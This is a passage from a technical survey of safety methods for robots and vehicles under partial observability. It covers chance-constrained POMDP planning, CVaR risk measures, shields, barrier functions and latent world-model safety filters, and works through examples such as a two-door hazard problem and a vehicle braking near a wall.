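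Constrained versions of these models limit the expected value of a second cost. If that cost is 1 for the first failure and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of failure, so the constraint can also limit that probability. *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025) writes the probability of safety as an expected reward, for robots that have to identify objects as well as locate them. Whether a place is safe then depends on what the objects are. Ten objects with three possible classes each have 59,049 combinations, so adding up the risk over all of them quickly becomes intractable. The paper proposes a faster computation that runs in real time.

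*Tree search* plans while the robot is running. It starts from the current belief and branches on each possible action and each reading that could follow. It returns only the next action, then searches again after the next reading. With four actions and two readings, a full tree of depth ten has about a billion branches, so practical planners such as POMCP sample the promising ones. Sampling can miss a rare failure, and most of these planners optimise average performance rather than the risk of failure. The earlier comparison with belief barriers used constrained planners of this type.

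*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (2016) modifies POMCP to maximise the expected total reward among policies whose worst possible total stays above a given value. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2025) extends tree search to probabilistic constraints on the belief in problems with continuous states, actions and observations.

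### Searching under a chance constraint

RAO*, an algorithm by Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), limits the probability of failure over a whole run. It takes the model, a finite number of steps, a set of forbidden states and a risk limit. It returns a conditional plan, which specifies an action for each sequence of readings.

The algorithm tracks the *execution risk*, the probability of entering a forbidden state before the run ends. At any belief, this equals the probability of being in a forbidden state now, plus the probability of not being in one multiplied by the average execution risk after the next action and reading. For beliefs it has not explored, the search uses an estimate that is never too high. If this estimate is above the risk limit, the search can discard the branch without losing an acceptable plan.

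The same optimism becomes a problem if the search stops early. Chatterjee and colleagues give a small example with a risk limit of 2/3. The search ends before it has examined one of the states and counts the risk from there as zero. The best plan appears to have a risk of 1/4, but its true risk is 3/4. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) also notes that an action can pass the pruning test and still violate the chance constraint.

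Santana and colleagues describe their policies as optimal among deterministic ones. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) disputes this, saying that their algorithm does not always return an optimal solution and gives no bound on the loss. The paper points to an alternative that runs in polynomial time, comes provably close to the optimum and satisfies the safety constraint.

Randomised policies can do better than deterministic ones under a chance constraint. If the robot always opens a door once one side is two readings ahead, its risk is 3.0% and it needs 2.7 readings on average. Under a 5% limit on overall risk, it could instead open after the first reading in 16.5% of runs, chosen at random. That raises the risk to 5% and lowers the average to 2.4 readings. But in those runs, the robot knowingly opens a door with a 15% risk, which a 5% limit at each decision would not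 permit.

Chatterjee and colleagues built a tree search that allows randomised policies and bounds the risk from above. It starts by assuming a risk of 100% and lowers this bound as simulations find sequences that end well, so anything unexplored counts as a failure. A linear program then chooses the probabilities of the next actions. With a strict time limit, the search may not lower the bound far enough, and the method then only approximates its guarantee. The algorithm limits the probability of a low total reward rather than the probability of reaching a forbidden state. A designer can convert the first kind of limit into the second by adding the running total to the state and forbidding states where the final total is too low, but this makes the model much larger.

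### Where to apply CVaR

Risk-averse planners replace an average in the cost calculation with a CVaR. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, credit a 2020 paper by Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues with studying general dynamic risk measures for POMDPs. Their own method applies CVaR to the next belief. Leaving out discounting, the value of a belief is

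V(b) = min over a of { average of c(s, a) under b + CVaR_δ of V(b′) }

Later that year they proposed another version. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, apply CVaR to the present state and average over the future:

V(b) = min over a of { CVaR_δ of c(s, a) under b + average of V(b′) }

Both methods take a model, a belief and a risk level, and return an action. Applying CVaR to the total cost of a run would be intractable, because the planner would have to track the whole distribution of that total.

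The two-door problem shows how much the choice matters. Suppose each reading costs 1, the robot must eventually open a door, and δ = 10%.

- With ordinary averages, the robot opens a door when one side is three readings ahead, at a risk of 0.55%.
- With CVaR on the immediate cost, it waits until one side is four ahead, at a risk of 0.1%.
- With CVaR on the next belief, it opens a door after a single reading, at a risk of 15%.

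In the last case, the second reading has a 25.5% chance of disagreeing with the first. The worst 10% of next beliefs therefore all return the robot's belief to 50%, and further readings appear worthless. The immediate cost is still an average, so opening a door appears to cost only 15. The risk measure undervalues information, so it makes the robot reckless here, although it was meant to make it cautious. If the robot could leave at a cost of 10, it would do so without taking any reading.

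The theory for both methods bounds the error of the computed value, not the probability of failure. When CVaR applies to the next belief, the error bound grows by a factor of 1/δ with each step, which is a factor of more than a billion for δ = 0.1 and ten steps. When CVaR applies to the immediate cost, the sampling error of the tree does not depend on δ, and the factor 1/δ enters only once, through the particle approximation of the belief. This bound is tighter but still too loose to use. With ten steps and 1,000 sampled beliefs per branching, the tree would need 10³⁰ branches, and the bound would still allow an error of about ten times the range of a single cost, which is almost the full range of the total cost.

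The evidence for the methods therefore comes from simulations. Pariente and Indelman ran each planner 500 times on four tasks, with 200 particles, δ = 0.1 and four seconds per decision. The table gives the average number of dangerous events per run for planners based on POMCPOW, a version of POMCP for continuous problems.

| Task | Average cost | CVaR on next belief | CVaR on immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
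| Navigating past obstacles in light and dark areas | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Chasing a target around danger areas | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Escaping ghosts in a maze | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

In the pushing task, CVaR on the immediate cost lowered the share of runs that reached the goal from 64% to 33%, because the object had to pass close to the obstacle. CVaR on the next belief gave less consistent results. With another planner, PFT-DPW, it increased collisions in the pushing task from 2.83 to 3.60 per run.

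The chasing task provides little evidence about hidden states. A step in a danger area gained 10 points with probability 90% and lost 90 points otherwise, so its average effect was zero and an ordinary planner had no reason to avoid it. CVaR would penalise that gamble even if the robot's position were fully observed.

### Barrier functions on finite beliefs

For a given action and reading, Bayes' rule is a fixed formula that turns one belief into the next. A POMDP can therefore be treated as a system that switches between a finite number of modes, one for each combination of action and reading. Vahs and colleagues describe a formalism that uses this view to define barrier-like certificates on beliefs. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) lists papers by Ahmadi and colleagues from 2018 and 2020 among the barrier methods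 for partially observed systems with known dynamics.

A certificate of this kind is a function B of the belief that is nonnegative at the initial belief and negative at every unacceptable one. It must also stay nonnegative after every action the policy takes and every observation that can follow. Given the model, a policy and a set of unacceptable beliefs, the method searches for such a function. Finding one proves that the policy never leads to an unacceptable belief. Vahs and colleagues point out that the formalism verifies policies but does not construct them.

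Suppose the robot is about to open the right door after two readings that indicate the left. The designer requires the computed risk to stay below 5% from then on, so B = 0.05 − b(right) = 0.02. If the robot takes another reading and it indicates the right door, the computed risk jumps to 15% and B becomes −0.10. A policy that takes another reading at this point therefore cannot have a certificate, even though the reading cannot hurt the robot and might prevent a mistake. The Gaussian belief barrier has the same problem with measurements.

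### Shields

A *shield* blocks every action that could make failure unavoidable. Carr and colleagues compute it from the *belief support*, the set of states with positive probability. The designer supplies the possible transitions and readings, the states to avoid and the states to reach. Computing the shield doesn't require probabilities, so it can protect an agent that is still learning them.

A belief support is *winning* if some policy reaches the goal from it with probability one and has no chance of entering a forbidden state. The shield permits an action only if every observation that could follow leads to a winning support. Like a safety filter, it returns the permitted actions for each support and leaves another controller to choose among them and pursue the goal.

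In the two-door problem, both readings are possible wherever the hazard is, so the support always contains both states and the shield never permits opening a door. If the task requires going through a door, no winning support exists and the method cannot produce a shield. If the sensor instead sometimes picked up a sound that only a hazard on the left can make, one such reading would remove the state with the hazard on the right from the support, and the shield would permit opening the right door.

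A controller that obeys the shield never enters a forbidden state. It also eventually reaches the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, but there is no limit on how long this takes. A shield that only avoids forbidden states can end up blocking every action.

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid tasks with 37 to 5,976 states, such as crossing a field of traps or reaching a goal without running out of fuel. Computing a shield took between 2 seconds and just under 3 minutes. They then trained agents by reinforcement learning for 5,000 episodes per task. An episode can contain at most one violation. The table gives averages over the six tasks for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE.

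| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros confirm that the software works, but they are not independent evidence of safety, because the simulated tasks had exactly the transitions the shield assumed. The gradual phase-out is more informative because it shows that an agent can learn from a shield to avoid most, but not all, dangerous actions. Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input helped it learn, but did not make it safe without the shield.

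Shields often sped up learning as well. In the trap field, an agent choosing random actions crashed after about 12 steps, while one choosing randomly among the actions the shield permitted reached the goal in about 47. In a task where the agent had to evade a faster robot, the shield seldom blocked an action and made little difference. In the fuel task, an unshielded agent did better when episodes were very short, because it risked running out of fuel and often did not run out.

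### Approximating the set of possible states

The guarantee depends on the list of possible transitions. For a shield that only avoids forbidden states, the list may include transitions that never happen, but these make the shield stricter than necessary. A shield that also guarantees reaching a goal needs the exact list. In both cases, a single missing transition can invalidate the guarantee, even if that transition is very unlikely.

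A particle filter cannot replace the belief support because it can miss unlikely states. If a state has a probability of 0.1%, 1,000 independent particles miss it 37% of the time. The shield would then permit actions that are unsafe in that state. A chance constraint would still hold if the total risk, including the risk from the missed state, stayed within its limit.

Dividing a continuous machine's state into cells raises the same issue. If a vehicle on a line moves 14 cm from an unknown point in a 10 cm cell, it can land in either of two cells, and the model has to include both. With Gaussian slippage it could land in any cell, including those beyond the wall, so a shield computed from that model would permit no actions. The designer has to set a maximum size for the noise, which is the same decision as choosing the error bound of a robust barrier.

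## Why the dynamics must be known in advance

A shield can fail because its model omits a single transition. Controllers for continuous machines use their models in more places, and an error in any of these places can cause a collision. The table uses the earlier examples of the vehicle near the wall and the robot at the two doors. In each row, the designer has one fact wrong.

| Where the model enters | What it supplies | Effect of an error |
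|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | The rate dh/dt that each input would produce | If an unmodelled slope adds 0.2 m/s, a vehicle commanded to stand still rolls toward the wall at 0.2 m/s. |
| Filter's prediction step | Where the belief moves between readings and how fast it spreads | If slippage adds 0.04 m² per second instead of 0.01, a known position has a standard deviation of 40 cm instead of 20 cm after four seconds without readings. |
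| Error bound | How far the estimate can be from the state | If the vehicle slips by up to 0.2 m per step instead of 0.1 m, the estimation error in the tube example can reach 0.5 m instead of 0.3 m. |
| Look-ahead | The states from which the vehicle can still stop | If the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 3.9, a vehicle at 2 m/s and 60 cm from the wall overshoots by 7 cm, although its value function is positive at 9 cm. |
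| POMDP update | The next belief after each action and reading | If the hazard switches doors with probability 5% after each reading, opening a door after two agreeing readings carries a risk of 8.5% instead of 3.0%. |

Measurements limit some of these errors. Readings from a position sensor repeatedly correct the belief toward the true position, so a wrong prediction step causes limited error while readings arrive. No reading corrects dh/dt in the same way, because the controller computes it for an input it has not yet applied. Conformal calibration can replace a modelled error bound with a measured one, but this requires recordings of the true state.

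### A slope that nobody modelled

Suppose the vehicle obeys dx/dt = u + 0.2 because of the slope, while the safety filter and the observer both assume dx/dt = u. The position sensor is perfect, both gains are 1, and the driver always asks for more speed than the filter allows. The controller then runs

u = 2 − x̂

dx̂/dt = u + (x − x̂)

The vehicle stops only when u = −0.2, and the estimate is then 2.2 m by the first equation. The estimate stays there under the second equation only if x − x̂ = 0.2, so the vehicle settles at 2.4 m. The drift adds 0.2 m through the barrier and another 0.2 m through the observer.

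If the vehicle starts at 1 m with a correct position estimate, it hits the wall at 0.35 m/s after about 1.4 seconds. Its estimate is then 1.85 m, so the controller still computes a margin of 15 cm.

With a barrier slope a and an observer gain L, the vehicle settles at 2 + 0.2/a + 0.2/L. Raising a or L reduces the overshoot but does not remove it, and a higher L also lets more sensor noise into the estimate.

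As with the biased sensor, the filter's computed uncertainty does not reveal the error. A Kalman filter that assumes 0.01 m² of slippage per second and has a gain of 1 still computes a standard deviation of 10 cm. A belief barrier with a 10% collision limit would use this figure to keep the mean another 13 cm back, and the vehicle would still settle at about 2.27 m.

The difference between the readings and the estimate reveals the error, because it averages zero when the model is right and here it settles at 0.2 m. An engineer who monitors this difference can tell that something is wrong but not what, because the observer would receive exactly the same signal if the vehicle were on level ground and the sensor's readings drifted forward by 0.2 m every second.

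### Why recorded data can mislead

An engineer who distrusts a hand-written model could instead fit one to recorded data. Suppose a pedestrian whom the car's sensors cannot detect is present 20% of the time. Driving fast causes a crash half the time when the pedestrian is present and is harmless otherwise. The records come from a human driver who can see the pedestrian, and who drives fast 5% of the time when the pedestrian is present and 90% of the time when the pedestrian is absent.

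The driver goes fast with a pedestrian present in 1% of all cases (0.2 × 0.05) and without one in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). Only 1 in 73 fast drives therefore involves a pedestrian, and the recorded crash rate for fast drives is 0.7%. A controller that drives fast without being able to see the pedestrian crashes on 10% of drives. More records would only make the 0.7% estimate more precise. The bias comes from *confounding*, in which a hidden variable influences both the recorded action and its outcome.

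Confounding can even reverse the ranking of two actions. In an example by Jing and Nakahira, a hidden variable has two equally likely values. Action 1 is always safe under the first value but only 10% safe under the second, when the recorded operator never uses it. Action 1 therefore appears 100% safe in the records, slightly better than action 0 at 97%. For a controller that cannot observe the variable, however, action 1 would be safe only 55% of the time, and action 0 would be safe 95% of the time.

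Their safety certificate compares actions by long-term risk. It starts from a reference policy, which may be quite crude. Let Q(x, t, u) be the probability that the system stays safe until the end of the run if the controller takes action u now and follows the reference policy afterwards. The certificate permits u if

Q(x, t, u) ≥ the average of Q over the actions the reference policy might choose

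At least one action always passes under any actuator limits, because the best action cannot be worse than the average. Many barrier conditions cannot guarantee this. If the reference policy would keep the system safe with probability above 1 − ε from the start, taking only permitted actions preserves that bound for the whole run. The certificate therefore requires a reference policy that is already safe enough from the initial state.

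The theory also assumes that the controller measures the visible state exactly, and that the hidden variable depends only on the present visible state. Past observations then add no information about the hidden variable, so the controller would gain nothing by tracking a belief about it. A pedestrian who stands at the kerb for several seconds would violate the second assumption, because observing the pedestrian's effect a second ago would make it more likely that the pedestrian is there now.

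The remaining problem is to obtain Q for the live system from confounded records. One option that Jing and Nakahira describe uses a *mediator*, a recorded quantity through which the action has its entire effect. Suppose the logs contain both the driver's choice and the car's actual speed, and a sticking throttle sometimes makes the two differ. Among cars that were actually moving fast, the crash rate is 0.7% if the driver had chosen to go fast and 35% if the driver had chosen to go slowly, since drivers who choose to go slowly have often seen a pedestrian. Drivers make these choices 73% and 27% of the time, so the rate for the live controller is

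0.73 × 0.7% + 0.27 × 35% ≈ 10%

The calculation fails if the pedestrian affects the actual speed in any other way, for example if a driver who has chosen to go fast then brakes for the pedestrian. That this never happens cannot be fully verified from the data. The method therefore requires knowing what causes what instead of knowing the dynamics.

Jing and Nakahira simulated a car on a road with alternating speed limits and hidden slippery patches. The recorded driver could see the patches and braked harder on them. The goal was to obey the limits throughout ten steps with at least 80% probability. Over 100 simulations of 100 runs each, their certificate met this goal. A discrete-time barrier function based on the recorded statistics did not, even though every action satisfied its condition.

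The comparison shows that confounding can make a standard safety filter fail. It is weaker evidence about whether the certificate would work with real records, because Jing and Nakahira gave their controller an unbiased Q instead of having it learn one.

### Allowing for the error, or estimating it

The simplest remedy for the unmodelled slope is to assume a bound on the drift. If the drift is at most 0.2 m/s in either direction, the barrier's speed limit must drop by 0.2 m/s for the drift and another 0.2 m/s for the observer's error, giving u ≤ 1.6 − x̂. The vehicle then stops at 2 m if the full drift pushes it toward the wall, at 1.6 m without drift, and at 1.2 m if the full drift pushes it away. A drift of 0.3 m/s would still carry the vehicle 0.2 m past the wall.

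Das, Wei and Burdick (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that such bounds can be hard to find and usually make the controller too conservative. Their alternative estimates the model error while the machine runs. Let Δ be the difference between the true rate of change of the state and the rate in the model. The estimator compares the measured state with what the model predicts, and its output Δ̂ follows

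dΔ̂/dt = λ(Δ − Δ̂)

where the designer chooses the rate λ. The safety filter adds Δ̂ to the model and reserves a margin for the remaining error.

Suppose the vehicle's drift is at most 0.5 m/s and changes by at most 0.1 m/s every second. With λ = 2 per second, the bound on the remaining error is 0.45e^(−2t) + 0.05. The filter therefore reserves 0.5 m/s at the start, 0.11 m/s after one second and eventually 0.05 m/s. If the true drift is a constant 0.2 m/s and the position is known, the vehicle stops at 1.95 m, compared with 1.7 m under a fixed reserve of 0.5 m/s.

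The designer still needs the general form of the model, a bound on its error and a bound on how quickly that error changes. The last bound is a problem when the error depends on the input. Das and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control with a wrong value for the car's mass. If the car is lighter than the model assumes, a given engine force accelerates it more and closes the gap to the car ahead faster. By the same equations, a braking force of 6,000 newtons decelerates a 1,500 kg car at 4 m/s² but a car loaded to 1,800 kg at only 3.3 m/s². This part of the error appears as soon as the brakes engage, so a bound on its rate of change also limits how abruptly the controller may brake.

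When the error acts through the same channel as the input, the controller can also cancel the estimated error directly. Das and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated car. For a simulated multirotor avoiding an obstacle, they instead put the estimate into the barrier condition.

Both methods assume that the controller measures the state, which limits their use under partial observation. Suppose there is no slope, but the position sensor's readings drift backwards by 0.2 m every second. The estimator registers this drift as the vehicle rolling away from the wall. To hold the apparent position, the controller drives the vehicle forward at 0.2 m/s until it hits the wall. Estimating an error in the dynamics therefore requires a sensor model the designer can trust.

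A controller can be called adaptive without learning the dynamics. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Liu and Belta, 2025) assumes an exact model, a known state and a finite list of disturbances with fixed, known probabilities. The controller adapts positive variables that multiply the barrier functions. Multiplying a barrier function by a positive number leaves the safe set unchanged but gives the solver more freedom to satisfy the constraints within the actuator limits. The method also extends CVaR barriers to systems whose input affects the safety margin only after several steps, while disturbances accumulate. In simulation, a wheeled robot stayed safe and was less cautious than with robust barriers. The method addresses infeasible constraints and excess caution, but a wrong model would still invalidate its safety guarantee.

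### Predicting the risk of each action

Updating a belief requires transition and observation models, which are often unavailable, for instance in medicine. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the belief with a summary of the last few observations and actions. A learned predictor uses this summary to estimate how likely each candidate action is to cause a safety violation soon.

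The controller discards actions whose predicted risk is above a threshold (0.25 in the glucose tests). To choose among the rest, it uses five learned estimates of each action's long-term value. For a low-risk action it relies mostly on the highest estimate, and for a high-risk action mostly on the lowest. If every action exceeds the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

The first application was insulin dosing for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The controller received a glucose reading every three minutes but no information about meals, and insulin acts with a delay. The controller trained on each virtual patient for a month and was then tested for 14 days. For each group of ten patients, the table gives the average share of time that glucose was in the target range and the average share below 70 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. PID is a classical feedback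 controller, and PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm without a safety constraint.

| Controller | Adults: in range | Adults: too low | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk predictor | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |
| POMDP planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 10.0% |
| PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 66.6% | 20.3% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 13.8% |

The risk predictor kept glucose in range longest in both groups and ran about nine times as fast as the planner, but it did not have the lowest share of dangerously low readings in either group. Adolescents using it spent about 2.7 hours a day below 70 mg/dL. The differences in time in range are also small compared with the standard deviation between patients, which was 12 points for adults and 16.5 for adolescents.

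In a simulated navigation task, the method had an average safety cost of 37, compared with 110 for PPO, but its average reward was also lower, at 5.4 compared with 11.4. Two constrained algorithms had even lower costs but negative average rewards. In a second task, five of the constrained algorithms had lower costs than the risk predictor, but each earned less reward.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.998 between predicted and realised risk in the glucose task. The realised risk uses the same formula as the prediction, with the actual next glucose value in place of the predicted one. The correlation therefore shows that the controller predicts the next value well, but not that the formula measures medical danger. The predicted risk was above the threshold in 48% of the steps. If these predictions are for the actions the controller took, no action passed the filter in those steps.

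The controller avoids the confounding in the pedestrian example because it learns from its own actions, rather than from those of someone who could see more than it can. But it has to make mistakes in order to learn, which is acceptable only in a simulator, and building the simulator requires a model of the patient. The method also assumes that the last 24 minutes contain the relevant information and that the real patient resembles the simulated one. Its theory bounds the error in the estimated value of actions but not the probability of a violation.

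### Safety filters in learned world models

Some dangers, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bottle, are hard to describe with equations. A *latent safety filter* learns both the dynamics and the safety margin from camera images. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent*. A learned transition function predicts the next latent for each action, and a classifier determines which latents count as failures. The encoder and the transition function together form a *world model*.

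In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) run a Hamilton-Jacobi analysis in this learned space, training the value function on futures that the world model predicts. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a failure during operation by giving an example, and counts anything with a sufficiently similar latent as that failure. The safety constraint therefore need not be fixed in advance, but the filter still relies on the learned dynamics.

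These dynamics are unreliable in situations unlike the training data. The filter tends to overestimate safety there, and Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that it can miss even failures it has seen before. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compare each predicted latent with the one computed from the next image, which resembles monitoring the difference between readings and estimate in the slope example. They use recent differences to construct a set of plausible prediction errors, and the filter uses the lowest safety value that any error in the set would produce.

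A more basic problem is that the latent state may not contain the quantity that matters. With a Kalman filter, the designer lists the state variables, and the filter computes an uncertainty for each one, including those that no sensor measures directly. A world model can't compute an uncertainty for a variable it never learned to represent. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calls the first case a known unknown and the second an unknown unknown. Hand-written models can have such gaps too, as the unmodelled slope shows, but an engineer can at least read through the list of variables.

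Kim and colleagues tested this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. It succeeded in all 20 trials with a colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone, because a colour image contains little information about temperature.

They then trained another world model that received only colour images but also had to reconstruct the infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera, though it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with both cameras. Its learned dynamics seem to have improved, although it was no better at estimating the temperature. The new model had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, whereas the original colour-only model wrongly predicted a failure after a lift.

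In the second test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could detect a spill but could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. With a tactile sensor on the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to correct the camera-only filter, setting its threshold from 50 recorded spills so that it would allow about 12% of spills. Rice then spilled in 14% of full-bottle trials with either filter. With an empty bottle, the filter with the tactile sensor allowed 60% of the harmless pouring motions, and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the tactile one, but it could not supply the information the camera missed, so the filter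 also blocked most safe actions.

A world model can also discard information that is visible in the image. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with one block in a random position. The camera showed the block, but a world model trained to predict its own next latent did not retain it. They compared this model with one that also learned to predict safety labels, and with a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

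The *overlap* measures what each latent retained. It is computed by grouping similar latents and actions into cells, then taking the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. To refuse every recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at least this share of safe actions. The filters that were tested could make finer distinctions within a cell. Each used a conformal threshold intended to accept at most 2% of hazards, and braked whenever it refused an action.

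| Source of the filter's latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target, yet the first accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The conformal bound covers hazards on average, so a filter can meet it by handling the walls well while missing the block. Checking prediction errors would probably not reveal this either. If the encoder drops the block from every image, the predicted latent and the latent computed from the next image both lack the block, so they can still agree.

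Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%, which was possible because the image showed the block. An encoder could not have recovered the temperature of the wax from an image that did not show it.

Mootz and colleagues tested one maze and one world model. They calibrated the filters on random actions and left for future work the task of extending the bound to actions that a planner proposes. The filter also needs a working backup manoeuvre and labelled examples of failure. The backup for the ball was braking, which they checked in 2,500 simulated runs. About 17% of the recorded actions led to a collision, and a designer without a simulator would have to collect those collisions on a real machine.

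## Where barrier functions are easy to construct

The ball in the maze was fairly easy to protect because braking always worked as a fallback. Every safety filter needs a barrier function for which some safe input always exists. Vahs and colleagues call constructing such functions for general nonlinear and stochastic systems "a largely open problem", but for some machines a designer can write one in a single line.

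A barrier function is easier to construct when safety can be measured as a distance, a few state variables describe the machine, and the input quickly affects the safety margin. It also helps if the actuators are strong relative to the machine's speed and the designer knows a manoeuvre, usually stopping, that leaves the machine safe indefinitely.

Published tests tend to use systems that meet these conditions. Vahs and colleagues simulated a robot on a line, where the margin was 10 − x, and a robot that located itself by bumping into walls, where the margin was the distance to an obstacle minus its radius. Both robots set their velocity directly. They modeled their floating platform as a double integrator, whose state is position and velocity and whose input is acceleration.

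In their 2023 paper, Vahs and colleagues also modeled a Crazyflie quadrotor as a double integrator, although a real quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. They converted each requested acceleration into roll and pitch angles and a thrust, which the drone's onboard controller tracked. The simpler model reduced the belief from 90 numbers to 27.

Such tests measure how well a method handles uncertainty once somebody has found a good margin, so they provide little evidence about machines for which no good margin is known. Singletary (2022), in *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, says barrier functions are less common on real machines because they need a very accurate model and can be hard to formulate properly.

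### A margin that includes the braking distance

As the reachability example showed, distance alone is not a valid barrier function for a vehicle that controls its acceleration, because the vehicle may be too close to the wall to stop. Suppose its speed is v, its distance from the wall is D, and its maximum braking deceleration is a = 5 m/s².

A valid margin subtracts the braking distance:

h = D − v²/(2a)

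At 10 m/s the vehicle needs 10 m. If u is its acceleration, the margin changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a)

Full braking, u = −a, makes this rate zero. The vehicle can therefore satisfy the barrier condition at every state where h ≥ 0, so h is valid under the actuator limit. With α(h) = h, the safety filter enforces u ≤ a(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s, it forbids acceleration at distances of 20 m or less and requires braking at 3 m/s² at 14 m and at the full 5 m/s² at 10 m.

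The valid margin now depends on speed as well as position, so it must allow for errors in both. If the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, and its position may be wrong by 1 m and its speed by 0.5 m/s, it needs 10.5²/10 + 1, or about 12 m. The same speed error adds about 1 m to the braking distance at 10 m/s and about 3 m at 30 m/s. A machine with only a position sensor has to infer its speed, so its speed estimate is the least accurate, and errors in that estimate matter more as it goes faster.

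Singletary applies a similar idea to robot arms. The barrier function is a constant times the distance to the obstacle, minus the arm's kinetic energy. For a single moving mass, this is the braking formula, with the constant as the braking force. With the constant at 250, a six-joint arm took 10.1 seconds to complete the part of its task near an obstacle. It took 6.9 seconds with the constant at 1,500 and 5.8 seconds without a barrier. A larger constant lets the arm move faster but relies on stronger motors.

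### When the input acts late

*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines the *relative degree* of a margin as the number of times one must differentiate it along the dynamics before the input appears. For the braking vehicle, the first derivative of the distance D is −v, which does not contain the input u, and the second is −u, so D has relative degree two. The filter cannot use u to satisfy an ordinary barrier condition on D, because the condition limits the present speed and u can only change the speed later.

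A *high-order barrier function* handles this by building a second margin from the first:

h₂ = dh/dt + γ₁h

The filter then enforces the barrier condition on h₂, with a constant γ₂. If h₂ stays nonnegative, h satisfies its own barrier condition and stays nonnegative too. When the barrier conditions use constants like these instead of more general functions, h is an *exponential barrier function*. Ames and colleagues define it for any relative degree using a row of gains on h and its derivatives. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control* (2020) treats it as a special case of the high-order form.

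For the vehicle, h₂ = γ₁D − v, so keeping the second margin nonnegative limits the speed to γ₁ times the remaining distance D. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers only states where both margins are nonnegative. With γ₁ = 1 per second, a vehicle 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s has h = 9 but h₂ = −1, so the guarantee does not apply.

This general construction also doesn't account for limited braking. When h₂ reaches zero, the condition requires a deceleration of γ₁v. With γ₁ = 1, that is 10 m/s² at 10 m/s, twice what the brakes can deliver. With γ₁ = 0.5, it is only 5 m/s², so the barrier is valid for speeds up to 10 m/s, but the vehicle now has to be 20 m from the wall at that speed instead of 10 m.

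*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) reports that in a simulated cruise control with limited force, whether the quadratic program had a solution depended heavily on the parameters. Adjusting them during operation helped.

The relative degree must also stay the same throughout the safe set, a condition that *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) includes in its definition. The corridor margin 1 − x² fails this requirement because the input drops out of its derivative at the centre line.

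### Following another car

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed but slows down behind other traffic, is a standard test case for barrier functions. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses the margin h = D − τv, where D is the gap to the car ahead, v is the controlled car's speed and τ is a time headway. Because the margin depends on speed, braking directly raises its rate of change, so the relative degree is one. *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws* (2020) takes τ from the rule that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h, which gives 1.8 seconds.

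A relative degree of one still doesn't make the margin valid under limited braking. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) points out that the margin can be positive while the car is going too fast to slow down in time. In the 2020 simulation, the car travels at 24 m/s behind another at 14 m/s, so the required gap is 43.2 m. If its brakes can deliver only 3 m/s², then at that gap closing in reduces the margin at 10 m/s while full braking restores it at only 1.8 × 3 = 5.4 m/s. The margin therefore becomes negative unless the car starts braking 3.5 m earlier.

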